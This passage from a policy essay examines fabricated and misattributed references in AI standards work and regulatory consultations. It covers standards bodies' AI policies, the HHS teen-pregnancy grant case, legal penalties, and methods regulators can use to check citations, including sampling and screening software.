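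A second proposal, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), covers emails, slides and other discussion. It began with a disagreement between its two authors. Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, had used AI to help express ideas on a mailing list. Stephen Farrell considers it rational to ignore messages that are largely machine output, since the reader can't know whether a person stands behind them. Feng decides on a position first, has an AI assistant draft it in English, and checks whether the draft matches what he meant.

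That check protects Feng's opinion from distortion, but it isn't enough for evidence. An invented study may fit an author's position perfectly, so the author also has to look the study up. Farrell and Feng name "hallucinated material" among the risks and tell senders to check their messages. They recommend openness about AI use and suggest that people may politely question a sender on the list. They also record an objection that declarations of AI use could become as common and useless as cookie banners.

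Farrell and Feng's firmest recommendation is that the IETF should develop guidelines. Their conclusion, in full, is "It's too early to say really."

### ESTA's ban

ESTA, a trade association that writes standards for stage lighting and other entertainment technology, took the opposite approach. On 28 January, ESTA (2026) approved a policy that prohibits any use of AI in developing its standards. Committee members and anyone who comments during a public review may not use AI to write a draft, support an opinion or justify a vote, and they may not submit any part of an ESTA draft to an AI tool "for any purpose whatsoever".

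If ESTA suspects that someone used AI, it asks for an explanation and looks for "AI fingerprints", patterns that supposedly identify machine-written text. It may use human judgement, detection software or both. If it finds fingerprints, it dismisses the comment or vote as non-responsive. In its policy, ESTA calls the dismissal irrevocable but also gives participants a right of appeal.

The ban has a clear advantage over the IEC and ISO guidance because breaking it has consequences. It might also reduce invented references if people obey it. But ESTA penalises how someone wrote a comment, whatever the quality of its evidence. It would dismiss an accurate comment translated by a chatbot, while a member who copied a reference to a nonexistent paper from another article would comply with the policy. ESTA admits that compliance depends on trust. Levine's objection therefore applies more strongly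 here, because people have more reason to hide AI use when they could lose their vote by disclosing it.

The ban on submitting drafts to AI also rules out most automated checks of whether sources support the claims citing them. ESTA defines AI as any machine that does things normally thought to need human intelligence, which probably includes its own detection software. A committee worried about false evidence would do better to dismiss claims whose sources nobody can produce.

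### NIST and CEN-CENELEC

NIST has come closest to this. In a December 2023 request for information about AI, it said that comments relying on studies or data "not widely published" should include copies. This makes commenters, who know where their sources came from, responsible for providing them, and it covers grey literature.

In the 2026 zero draft, Amironesei and Dunietz instead ask reviewers to disclose any use of AI assistants and to make sure that real-world insights are accurate. They say they want advice and references that go beyond what an AI assistant could easily supply. This would discourage generic comments, but they don't ask reviewers to confirm that the references they cite exist.

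NIST also reviews scientific manuscripts by its own staff before they go to a publisher. Typically five people read each one, and NIST expects them to ensure that the data support the conclusions. NIST's published list of aims for the review covers figures, grammar and units of measurement but has no separate item for references.

The largest gap is at CEN-CENELEC, whose standards matter most for the EU's AI Act. It does not appear to have published rules on how committee members may use AI or check sources. IEC and ISO guidance covers European experts when they work in those organisations' committees, but that guidance was not written for CEN-CENELEC committees. National standards bodies may have rules for the experts they appoint. When CEN-CENELEC adopted its emergency measures in October 2025, it aimed to have the main AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That schedule leaves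 committee members little time to look up sources unless they are assigned to do so.

### Whether false references have reached AI standards

No one appears to have publicly documented a false reference in a contribution to an AI standard. Hilliard complained about poorly reasoned emails, and Farrell and Feng describe hallucinated material as a risk but give no example.

This is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Outsiders exposed all eight documented cases in government reports and submissions, but they can't read most working documents at ISO, IEC and CEN-CENELEC. A committee that found an invented paper would also probably not announce it.

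The IETF would be the easiest place to look because its drafts and mailing lists are public. A researcher could extract the reference lists from several years of Internet-Drafts and check whether the rate of false references has risen since 2022. The result would be weak evidence about SC 42, though, because internet standards mostly cite other technical specifications. To estimate the rate in AI standards, ISO and IEC would have to check a sample of contributions themselves or let a researcher do it in confidence.

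## What the law requires of regulators and submitters

US, EU and UK law contain no general ban on citing a paper that doesn't exist. Courts ask whether a public body had adequate reasons for its decision, so a false reference matters to them mainly if the decision depended on it. People who send false references to a regulator seldom face a penalty, because the main offences apply only to those who knew the reference was false.

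### Hennepin County v. HHS

The court case closest to the problem is about grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. The US Congress has paid for local programmes with this aim since 2010, and it set aside $101 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to programmes that copy ones "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest pays for tests of new ideas. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications on new terms, which would require grantees to teach abstinence and "body literacy". HHS defined body literacy as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants, and two counties and two non-profit groups sued.

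The notices cited seven articles to support body literacy. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked them up and reported in a sworn declaration that five could not be found as cited. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes her findings. Two of the five appeared to be completely made up. The other three were not in the journals named, but their titles resembled those of articles in other journals.

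Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes two of these real articles. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions. The other reviewed family planning methods based on fertility awareness, but HHS cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. So two of the seven references were apparently fabricated and three were probably misattributed, and at least two of those three also didn't support the claims they were cited for. Crosscheck, a little-known website, exaggerates when it concludes that five of the seven "were not real".

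In his 19 August ruling, Judge Christopher Cooper found it remarkable that the notices cited such studies and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, and the department did not answer the *Washington Post*'s request for comment, according to HealthDay (2026).

Cooper held that the new policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which US courts set aside agency decisions that are unreasonable or poorly explained. The false references played a small part in this. They take up one sentence of a 61-page opinion, plus the quotation from Talmor. Cooper gave several other reasons:

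- The notices were too vague. They barred grantees from "normalizing" sexual activity among minors but never defined the word.
- HHS had ignored evidence against its policy, including evidence that abstinence-only teaching generally doesn't reduce teenage pregnancy.
- Congress had funded abstinence-only education separately, which suggested that it did not want this programme limited to the same approach.
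- HHS had abandoned several of its earlier positions without acknowledging the change or explaining it.

The policy would almost certainly have failed even if all seven references had been perfect. The references mattered most to the body-literacy requirement, which they were cited to support. Even there, Cooper could point to HHS's own statement about a "near absence" of body-literacy standards nationwide, so HHS could hardly show that such teaching was already proven.

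Government lawyers have also treated the other grounds as more important. In *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss*, Miller, Judge and Benson (2026) argued that Cooper's ruling did not apply to a later case about family planning grants. They distinguished the cancelled grants, the automatic exclusion of applicants and the unexplained change of policy, but did not mention the citations. This is weak evidence, since lawyers have little reason to raise an embarrassing fact they don't need to answer.

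The ruling is also provisional. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops HHS from implementing the policy until the court decides the case. Judge Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, because another court may have sole authority over them. He warned that his conclusions could change once he had the full record. The government had barely defended the policy's merits, saying it had too little time to do so fully.

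In September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the unspent money. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September, shows no ruling after Cooper's. With less than a week left in the financial year, about $100 million remained unspent, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). According to Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026), Hennepin County's lawyers alleged in October that the government had illegally awarded funds to a contractor with links to President Trump.

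At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a milder reading of the notices. Cooper refused to consider it because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia may review only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. That principle could matter more to AI regulators than his remark about the citations. The White House replaced invented references in its children's health report with real ones, but the principle should stop an agency from doing the same to save a rule in court. The agency would have to reconsider the decision and issue it again.

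### What US agencies owe to commenters

HHS didn't have to invite comments on its notices, because US law exempts grants from the usual consultation. The plaintiffs' first formal chance to challenge the references was in court.

An agency proposing a binding rule normally has to respond to every significant comment, meaning one whose point, if true, could require a change to the proposal. If the agency ignores one, a court can suspend the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to a concern commenters raised.

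An agency has much more reason to check the sources it relies on than those cited in the comments it answers. If it bases a minimum light level for face-matching tests on a paper that doesn't exist, and has no other evidence, a court could set the requirement aside. If three sound studies also support the level, the court would probably uphold the requirement, because judges must by law consider whether an error did any harm.

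Opponents of a rule should check its references early, because US courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. A company that discovers an invented paper a year later may be too late. There are exceptions. An agency must be able to justify its key assumptions even if nobody questioned them, and commenters can't be blamed for missing a reference that first appeared in the final rule. A comment that shows that a central requirement relies on a false reference is significant, so the agency has to respond to it.

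Much US consultation on AI falls outside these duties. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan, but the plan was not a binding rule and the White House had no legal duty to reply. NIST also has no such duty when it asks for information or invites comments on voluntary guidance.

### Information quality and "gold standard science"

The Information Quality Act of 2000 also provides a way to correct false references in information that federal agencies distribute to the public. Under the Act, the Office of Management and Budget requires each agency to set quality standards and to let affected people request corrections and appeal refusals. In 2019 it told agencies to aim to answer within 120 days. A company could use this procedure, without suing, if a NIST report criticised its product based on an invented paper.

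The Act generally doesn't cover comments that outsiders file in a docket, because the agency is only making them available. It can apply if the agency repeats a commenter's claim in a way that suggests agreement. An official who copies the night-time error rate into a published analysis therefore makes the agency responsible for the quality of that figure.

The Act's main weakness is enforcement. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives outsiders no legal right to correct information. An agency may be embarrassed if it rejects a well-founded request, but a judge is unlikely to overrule it for doing so. The request may still help in a later lawsuit as proof that the agency knew about the problem.

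President Trump's executive order on "gold standard science", signed on 23 May 2025, has a similar weakness, because none of its nine criteria specifically requires anyone to confirm that a cited work exists. Agencies must use and produce science that meets the criteria, which include reproducibility, transparency, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. A study that was never carried out could not meet the reproducibility criterion. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings, with some exceptions.

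Each agency oversees its own compliance with the order through a senior official chosen by the agency's head, and outsiders can't sue to enforce it. Many scientists objected that this arrangement lets political appointees overrule scientific judgement. It also did not prevent HHS from publishing the body-literacy references 13 months after Trump signed the order. Commenters can still cite the order when they ask an agency to produce a study, and the agency would find it awkward to refuse.

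### False names and false papers

The most detailed official US advice on suspicious comments is mainly about who wrote them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, adopted it in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The advice covers mass comments, which arrive in large numbers with similar wording; computer-generated comments, whose content comes from software; and falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not submit them.

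In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held a consultation on internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced another 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent.

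The Conference advised agencies to consider software that groups identical comments and tools that make automated submission harder. It also suggested letting people have their names removed from comments they didn't write. These measures would do little about false references, since someone who passes an identity test can still submit an invented study, and anonymity doesn't mean that a comment's references are false.

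Some of the Conference's reasoning does apply to false references. It observed that a false name matters more when the value of a comment depends on who is speaking. A nurse's account of a faulty hospital system is worth little if the nurse does not exist, but the strength of an argument about a rule's wording does not depend on who makes it. Regulators can assess a false reference in the same way, by asking how much of the comment depends on trusting its author.

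### What a submitter risks

The main US criminal law on lying to the government covers both sworn and unsworn statements to federal agencies. A violation carries up to five years in prison. A prosecutor must show that the statement was false, that it could have influenced the agency's decision, and that the person made it "knowingly and willfully". The Department of Justice interprets that phrase to mean that the person knew the statement was false and knew that making it was unlawful.

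A campaigner who submits a study invented by a chatbot, believing it exists, has therefore not committed this crime, however careless they were. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but only if the person strongly suspected the study was fake and took steps to avoid finding out, so failing to click a link isn't enough. The campaigner's legal position changes if someone tells them the study doesn't exist and they submit it again. There is no well-known prosecution of a commenter over a hallucinated reference.

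Penalties are easier to impose on people who have a closer relationship with the authority. The table compares some of the main rules.

| Who | Law | State of mind required | Maximum or typical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone commenting to a US agency | Federal false-statement law | Knew the statement was false and acted willfully | Five years in prison |
| A consultancy paid by the US government | False Claims Act | Knew the claim for payment was false, or was reckless about it | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
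| A company giving information to a UK merger inquiry | Enterprise Act 2002 | Knew the information was false or misleading, or was reckless about it | Two years in prison |
| A company answering an authority's request under the EU's AI Act | AI Act, Article 99 | None specified, but negligence or intent affects the fine | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| A lawyer filing a document in a US federal court | Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules | Failed to make a reasonable inquiry | A fine, costs or referral to a disciplinary body |

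The AI Act's penalty is the most relevant to companies that develop AI. A developer that cites an invented safety study when a national authority asks about its system could be fined even if nobody meant to deceive. For smaller companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. The penalty applies to answers to an authority's request for information, so it probably doesn't cover a voluntary response to a public consultation.

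A consultancy is unlikely to be liable under the False Claims Act for one bad footnote, because the falsehood must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. Liability is more likely if much of a report's literature review was invented, especially if the firm certified that it had checked the sources. For most contracts, a refund clause, which Australia might have wanted for Deloitte's report, is simpler than a lawsuit.

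### Why courts are harder on lawyers

Courts can punish lawyers for false references without proof that they lied. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments and factual claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Citing a judgment without looking it up clearly falls short. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing judgments that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. They had made matters worse by standing by the invented judgments after the court asked for copies.

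English courts take a similar view. In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges referred the lawyers involved to their professional regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. Contempt would depend on what the lawyer knew, but a lawyer could be referred for incompetence regardless.

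Courts can also sanction people who represent themselves. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court found that a man without a lawyer had cited 24 cases, of which only two were genuine. It dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's costs. He said that an online consultant had prepared the brief.

These cases are a poor model for public consultations. A lawyer is trained, owes a duty to the court and can lose their licence, and the opposing party pays its own lawyers to deal with every invented judgment. A person who comments on an AI rule usually hasn't signed a promise to make a reasonable inquiry. The FCC imposes a similar duty on licence applicants and companies under investigation, who must have a reasonable basis for their written factual statements, but it doesn't generally extend that duty to people who comment on its regulations.

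Two features of Rule 11 would suit regulators better than its fines. A party seeking a penalty must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and the judge must limit any penalty to what is needed to deter others from doing the same. A regulator could copy both by telling a submitter about a missing source and allowing three weeks for a reply. This would be much gentler than the exclusion of the Hancock declaration, but the declaration was sworn expert evidence.

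### The EU and the UK

The European Commission must consult widely before it proposes legislation. Under its own guidelines, it publishes summaries of the responses and explains how it took them into account. Unlike American agencies, it has no general duty to answer each significant point. A company would have little chance of overturning a law because the summary left out its argument.

EU courts can examine the evidence behind a decision. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", even on complex economic questions where the Commission has some discretion. Courts have since applied this test to scientific assessments. In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens because the EU's scientific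 committee had made a serious error in assessing a study it relied on. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. A classification that depended on an invented study should be easier to challenge than this one, which relied on a real study.

The test could become important for AI because the Commission can add new uses to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. When it does, it must consider, among other things, evidence of past harm, such as reports and documented allegations sent to national authorities. If the Commission added a use mainly because of a study that turned out not to exist, an affected company would have a serious argument against the decision. The company would also have to show that the decision affected it closely enough to bring a case, which is often difficult in the EU courts. A campaign group would usually find this even harder, though it could complain to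 the European Ombudsman.

UK public bodies have no general duty to consult, but many statutes require them to, and any consultation must be fair. Judges apply four tests known as the Gunning principles, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). The body must consult while it can still change its mind, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time, and conscientiously consider the replies. An official can satisfy the last test with an accurate summary of the main arguments, without replying to every respondent.

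The duty to give proper information applies to the government's own evidence. In *Moseley*, a council's consultation was unlawful partly because its documents gave people a misleading picture of the alternatives. A consultation paper on face matching that relied heavily on an invented study could be unlawful for a similar reason, since respondents would have spent their time arguing about a study that never took place.

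A UK court can also overturn a decision for a mistake of fact. *E v Home Secretary* (2004), an asylum case, set out four conditions. The decision-maker must have been wrong about a fact or about what evidence was available. The correct position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning, and the person complaining must not have been responsible for it. A fabricated reference could easily meet the first two conditions, because the journal's editor can confirm that the journal never published the article. An unsupported citation would meet the second condition less easily, since experts may disagree about what a study shows. The last condition would stop a company from challenging a decision over a false reference that it had supplied.

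Time limits make all these remedies less useful. A challenge in the EU courts must normally begin within two months, and a claim for judicial review in England and Wales must be made promptly and normally within three months. Six months passed before journalists reported the false references in Newfoundland's health plan. UK judges can extend the time for good reason, but anyone who relies on the press to find false references runs a considerable risk of missing the deadline.

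### Should one false reference sink a submission?

Some people want regulators to reject any submission that contains a fabricated reference, because someone who cites a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it and may have been just as careless with everything else. Officials could then spend their limited time on people who checked their sources. A strict rule would also give companies and consultants a strong reason to check their references, since they now lose little if a false one is discovered.

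It is legally dangerous for a US agency proposing a rule to discard a whole comment because of one bad citation. The agency must respond to significant points, and a bad footnote doesn't make the comment's other points insignificant. If it discarded the only comment that identified a fatal flaw in its proposal, a court could suspend the rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Ohio v. EPA*. A UK body with a blanket policy of discarding such responses would struggle to show that it had conscientiously considered them. The European Commission has more freedom, but it would lose information for no obvious benefit.

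Discarding submissions that contain fabricated references would also do the most harm to people with few resources to check them. A large company can pay someone to check forty references. A teacher who used a chatbot to help describe how exam-monitoring software treats disabled pupils may not know that it invents papers, and the teacher's experience may be the most valuable part of the comment. Automated checks would add to the unfairness, because in several audits about nine in ten of the references they flagged were false alarms. People who cite foreign-language papers or unpublished reports would be especially likely to have their comments discarded over a source that exists. Opponents could also search each other's footnotes for a single mistake instead of answering the arguments.

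It makes more sense to ask which parts of the submission depend on the false reference and which depend on trusting the author. Suppose the campaign group's comment on face matching makes three points:

1. An invented study shows that systems fail after dark.
2. The draft rule defines "low light" in two incompatible ways.
3. The group's volunteers recorded 60 mistaken matches outside one railway station.

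The regulator should disregard the first point unless the group can produce another source. The second point is unaffected, because anyone can read the draft and see whether the definitions conflict. The third is harder to assess, because the regulator has only the group's word for those 60 cases, and the group has just shown that it doesn't always check what it submits. The regulator can reasonably ask for the records before giving the figure much weight.

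This approach takes work because an official must read the comment to separate its points. Careless submitters also face a lighter penalty than they would under a strict rule. But losing credibility is a real penalty for a trade association or consultancy whose submissions consist largely of its own data. If nearly everything in a submission depends on invented sources, as in a literature review with two genuine references out of 24, the regulator can disregard nearly all of it without a special rule.

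The courts treated HHS less harshly than advocates of discarding submissions would treat a member of the public. Cooper gave the false references one sentence and spent about a dozen pages on whether the policy was lawful, reasonable and properly explained. Someone who submits one bad reference should get at least that much consideration.

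## How much a regulator can check, and at what cost

To judge each part of a submission on its evidence, a regulator has to open some of the sources, but it can rarely open them all. At ten minutes per reference, one official would need about four years to look up 40,000 references, roughly the number in 4,000 substantial comments. The regulator can reduce this to a couple of months by asking submitters for better references and using software to check the easy ones. For a typical consultation on AI, one official could do the most important checks in about a week.

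### What to ask of submitters

Submitters can do some of this checking more cheaply than officials, because they should already have the sources open. A regulator can ask them for each source's identifier, a copy of the source, the passage that supports the claim, with its page number, and a declaration that someone has checked the references. Regulators of food, medicines and pesticides already ask for much of this.

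The closest precedent for a public consultation is a rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, including those that use AI. The rule, *Submission of documents to Dockets Management Staff* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who files a comment or petition to enclose a copy of every source they cite. They need not enclose federal laws, reported federal court cases, FDA documents that are routinely public, or recognised textbooks that the agency can easily get. They must submit any foreign-language source in the original, with a verified English translation.

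If FDA staff notice that a submission breaks these rules, they return it and say which provisions it breaks, and the sender can correct and resubmit it. If the agency has already filed the submission, it disregards only the part that doesn't comply. This fits well with a US agency's duty to consider the other significant points in a comment. It is unclear how strictly the FDA applies the copy rule to ordinary comments. Filing a submission means only that staff found no technical deficiency in it.

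Asking for copies of every cited source would be excessive for most consultations. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns the requirements of medicines regulators, has a more selective guideline for drug companies. ICH (2024) tells them to supply every reference cited in the Clinical Overview, a critical summary of the evidence in humans, but only the important references from more detailed documents. They must be able to produce the rest immediately on request. An AI regulator could likewise ask for copies of the few sources behind a submission's main claims.

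A regulator can often check whether a source supports a claim by reading a single page. Kenya's *Guidelines for registration of veterinary pesticide products* (2022) tell applicants who cite a publication for a test method to enclose full references and copies of the relevant pages. Asking for the relevant pages is probably the most useful practice for a regulator to borrow, because finding the right passage is a slow part of the check and software often misses it in a full paper. A submitter who has to give a page number must also either open the source or invent the number.

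The format of the reference list also affects how reliably software can check it. In its *Guidance on the assessment of the efficacy of feed additives*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asks companies for their references as an .RIS file, which labels the author, title and journal of each work. Software can read these labels directly, so it avoids the damaged PDF text that caused most of the false alarms in İlter's first study. Reference managers can export such a file in seconds, and people who don't use one could fill in a web form with a box for each detail.

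Existing declarations are less useful because none of them specifically confirms that someone opened the cited sources. The FDA treats every submission as a statement that its contents are true to the best of the sender's knowledge. In an application form in EFSA's *Scientific and technical guidance for the preparation and presentation of an application*, the company confirms that it has supplied all relevant existing data. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, says it wants organisations to declare any use of AI and explain how they used it, including the human input.

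A regulator could add a tick-box statement to its submission form: "We have opened every source cited here and confirmed that it supports the claim." Some people would tick the box without reading it, but others would go back to their sources. A trade association that ticked it falsely would also find it harder to blame a chatbot for citation errors.

### The burden on small submitters

Companies that apply to sell a medicine or pesticide have staff to assemble a file and expect to earn money from the approval. A teacher who comments on exam-monitoring software has neither advantage. Mocan and colleagues found no free copy of 23% of the references they tried to download. At that rate, someone who cited forty papers would have to buy about nine of them, spending about $370 if each cost $40.

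Copyright also makes it harder to require copies of cited papers. EFSA makes applicants responsible for obtaining permission to share the papers they send. A volunteer is unlikely to negotiate a licence, so a strict rule might lead them to leave out good evidence. A short quotation with a page number usually avoids this problem. If officials need the whole paper, they can use a library subscription or ask to see the submitter's copy privately.

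In one type of FDA hearing, a participant can petition for relief if the filing requirements are an unreasonable financial burden (*Submissions to a Board*, Code of Federal Regulations). But people who can't manage the original filing may not manage a petition either, so it would be simpler to require less from the start.

| Submitter | What the regulator could reasonably ask for |
|---|---|
| Individual or small charity | A link or enough detail to find each source, and help if officials can't find it |
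| Company, trade association or large campaign group | A machine-readable list with identifiers, the page behind each main claim, and a declaration |
| Paid consultancy or applicant for an approval | All of the above, plus copies of the sources behind the main conclusions |

Standards committees could treat their contributors like the companies in the second row, since most contributors are professionals whom the committee knows.

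### What a random sample can find

An official who can't check a whole list can check some of it at random. Suppose a list has N references, k of them false, and the official checks n. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n references from N, and C(N − k, n) of those choices contain no false reference. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

South Africa's draft AI policy listed 67 references, at least six of them fabricated. The first reference an official picked would have had a 61 in 67 chance of being sound. If that one was sound, the next would have had a 60 in 66 chance, and so on. Multiplying ten of these fractions gives 0.36, so ten checks would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one fabricated reference. The table shows how the chance changes for a list of this length. These figures assume that the official recognises a false reference when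 they look it up.

| References checked | One false | Two false | Six false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 14% | 38% |
| 10 | 15% | 28% | 64% |
| 20 | 30% | 51% | 89% |
| 40 | 60% | 84% | Over 99% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false reference among the 67, the official would need to check 26 if six were false, but 64 if only one was. Most affected papers contain only one or two false references, so sampling is a poor way to show that a document has none. If the official checked 20 references and found them all sound, that would be weak evidence that the other 47 were sound too.

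A small sample is much more likely to catch a document with many fabricated references than one with only a few. The urology paper that Topaz and colleagues found had 18 fabricated references out of 30, so checking five at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one. A sensible rule is to check about five references in each long submission, and the whole list if any of those five is false.

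A random sample can also show how common false references are across a docket. If an official picks 300 references at random from all the submissions and finds every one sound, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the docket's references are false. An official who instead picks references that look odd will probably find more errors, but can't use the result to estimate a rate.

### Why most flags will be wrong

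Software can check every reference, whereas a sample can miss false ones by chance. But software also makes mistakes. Its **sensitivity** is the share of false references it flags, its **specificity** is the share of real references it doesn't flag, and its **precision** is the share of its flags that are right. Precision depends on how common false references are. If false references are rare, a tool can have high sensitivity and specificity and still be wrong in most of its flags.

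If a docket has 40,000 references and 0.3% of them are fabricated, it contains 120 fabricated references. This assumed rate is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical papers. If the regulator's tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, it will flag 96 of the fabricated references and about 1,595 of the 39,880 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
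| Fabricated | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Real | 1,595 | 38,285 | 39,880 |
| Total | 1,691 | 38,309 | 40,000 |

Of the 1,691 flags, 96 correctly identify fabricated references. That is a precision of 5.7%, compared with the 10% İlter measured in his first pass, and it means about 17 of every 18 flags are false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, one official would need about 280 hours, or seven and a half weeks, to review them all. That is about three hours for each fabricated reference found, and the check misses another 24.

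These figures change a good deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,691 | 96 | 6% | 280 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 1,709 | 114 | 7% | 285 |
| Specificity of 99% | 495 | 96 | 19% | 80 |
| Specificity of 60% | 16,048 | 96 | 0.6% | 2,700 |
| 1.91% fabricated, as on SSRN | 2,181 | 611 | 28% | 360 |

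The cost depends mainly on specificity, because nearly all the references are real. The 60% row is realistic, since Hallucinator achieved about that in Badalova and Mayr's test. A regulator should usually prefer the tool that raises fewer false alarms, even if it misses a few more fabrications. Before relying on a tool, the regulator should test it on a few hundred references from its own past dockets.

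An official should first spend a minute or two searching for each flagged title, and contact the submitter only if the search fails. Sending every flag straight to the submitter would save the 280 hours, but most of these messages would go to people who had cited real works, and an accusing tone would justifiably annoy them. A neutral request, such as "We could not find this source; please send a link or a copy", is fair to everyone.

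### Which references to check first

An invented paper can do a lot of harm if a legal requirement is based on it, but does little if it appears only in a comment that nobody relied on. A regulator should therefore start with its draft decision and check the sources it relies on.

1. **List every source the decision relies on.** This includes sources that officials found themselves and those cited in a consultant's report. If the draft takes a finding from a report, the official follows the footnotes to the original study.
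2. **Check all of these sources.** The official confirms that each one exists, reads the passage that supports the claim and looks for a retraction.
3. **Screen the other references with software.** Officials look first at submissions with several flags, since the audit of computational linguistics papers found that these were much more likely to contain a false reference.
4. **Take a random sample of what the software can't judge.** Most of this will be websites and grey literature.
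5. **Give submitters time to correct errors.** They may have mistyped a title or know where to find an obscure report.
6. **Publish the result.** The docket should show what officials searched for, when they searched, what they found and how the submitter replied.

The second step should take priority even though it is slow. If a decision relies on 60 sources and each takes 40 minutes to check properly, checking them all takes 40 hours. At the rates for medical journals, about five of the 60 citations would have a major error, while the chance that any were fabricated would be less than one in five.

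Screening can begin when submissions arrive, but the second step has to wait until officials know which sources they will rely on. They should do it before lawyers and ministers approve the text, while claims are still easy to remove. If a source fails, officials have to ask whether the requirement still makes sense without it, rather than just find another paper to cite.

When regulators publish their results, "not found" is a better label than "fabricated" for a reference they can't locate, unless someone has shown that the work can't exist. Regulators should also publish how many references they checked and how many were sound, because nobody has yet measured how common unsound references are in submissions.

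Publishing submissions also lets outsiders help check them for free. According to EFSA's *Guidance on safety evaluation of sources of nutrients*, EFSA publishes the public version of an application once it declares the application valid, and later invites comments from third parties. Competitors and campaigners can then look for errors. An AI regulator could publish all the reference lists from a consultation as one file so that researchers can run their own checks, but it shouldn't count on this help for consultations that attract little interest.

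### The FDA's Elsa

The FDA's experience gives an agency short of staff a reason to be cautious about leaving the checking to its own AI tools. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a language model, to help its staff read, summarise and write regulatory documents. The next month CNN reported complaints that Elsa invented studies.

CNN interviewed six current and former employees about the FDA's Elsa, according to Gizmodo. Three described it as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism reported that another complained of losing time to the extra vigilance Elsa required. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that the FDA's head of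 AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem.

These four articles all draw on CNN's report, so they provide less evidence than four independent reports would. Medical Economics mentions a separate investigation by STAT News, in which a staff member also described hallucinated studies and regulatory citations. The employees' accounts are credible because other language models make the same mistakes. But the accounts don't include an error rate or show that an invented study affected a decision about a drug.

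Walsh also said Elsa had no internet access, for security reasons, RAPS reported. This protects companies' confidential data, but a model without a connection or an up-to-date copy of an index can't check whether a recent paper exists.

The FDA has since tied Elsa more closely to its own records. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, lets staff search more than 40 internal data systems through a platform that combines them. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) warns that an error in one search could now spread through a whole review. Access to real records should reduce Elsa's need to answer from memory, but staff still have to check what it writes.

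The FDA may lack the staff to make these checks. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them the next month. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). An agency that adopts AI because it is short of staff is also likely to lack the people to check the AI's output.

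It is safer to have ordinary software look up references in outside indexes, which requires sending only the titles and identifiers of published works. The tool that drafted a document should never be the only check on the document's references.

### Someone who sets out to deceive

All these checks work best against careless errors. Suppose a company opposes the restriction on face matching after dark and invents a study in which the systems work perfectly at night. It has a language model write the paper, publishes it under invented names in a journal that accepts anything, and gets a valid DOI. The paper passes the existence check because its record matches the reference, and it passes the support check because it contains the claim. The journal has not retracted it, and the company encloses a copy and signs the declaration.

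None of the eight known cases in official documents and submissions appears to involve such a plan. But parts of it have already happened elsewhere. Spinellis, for example, found machine-written articles.

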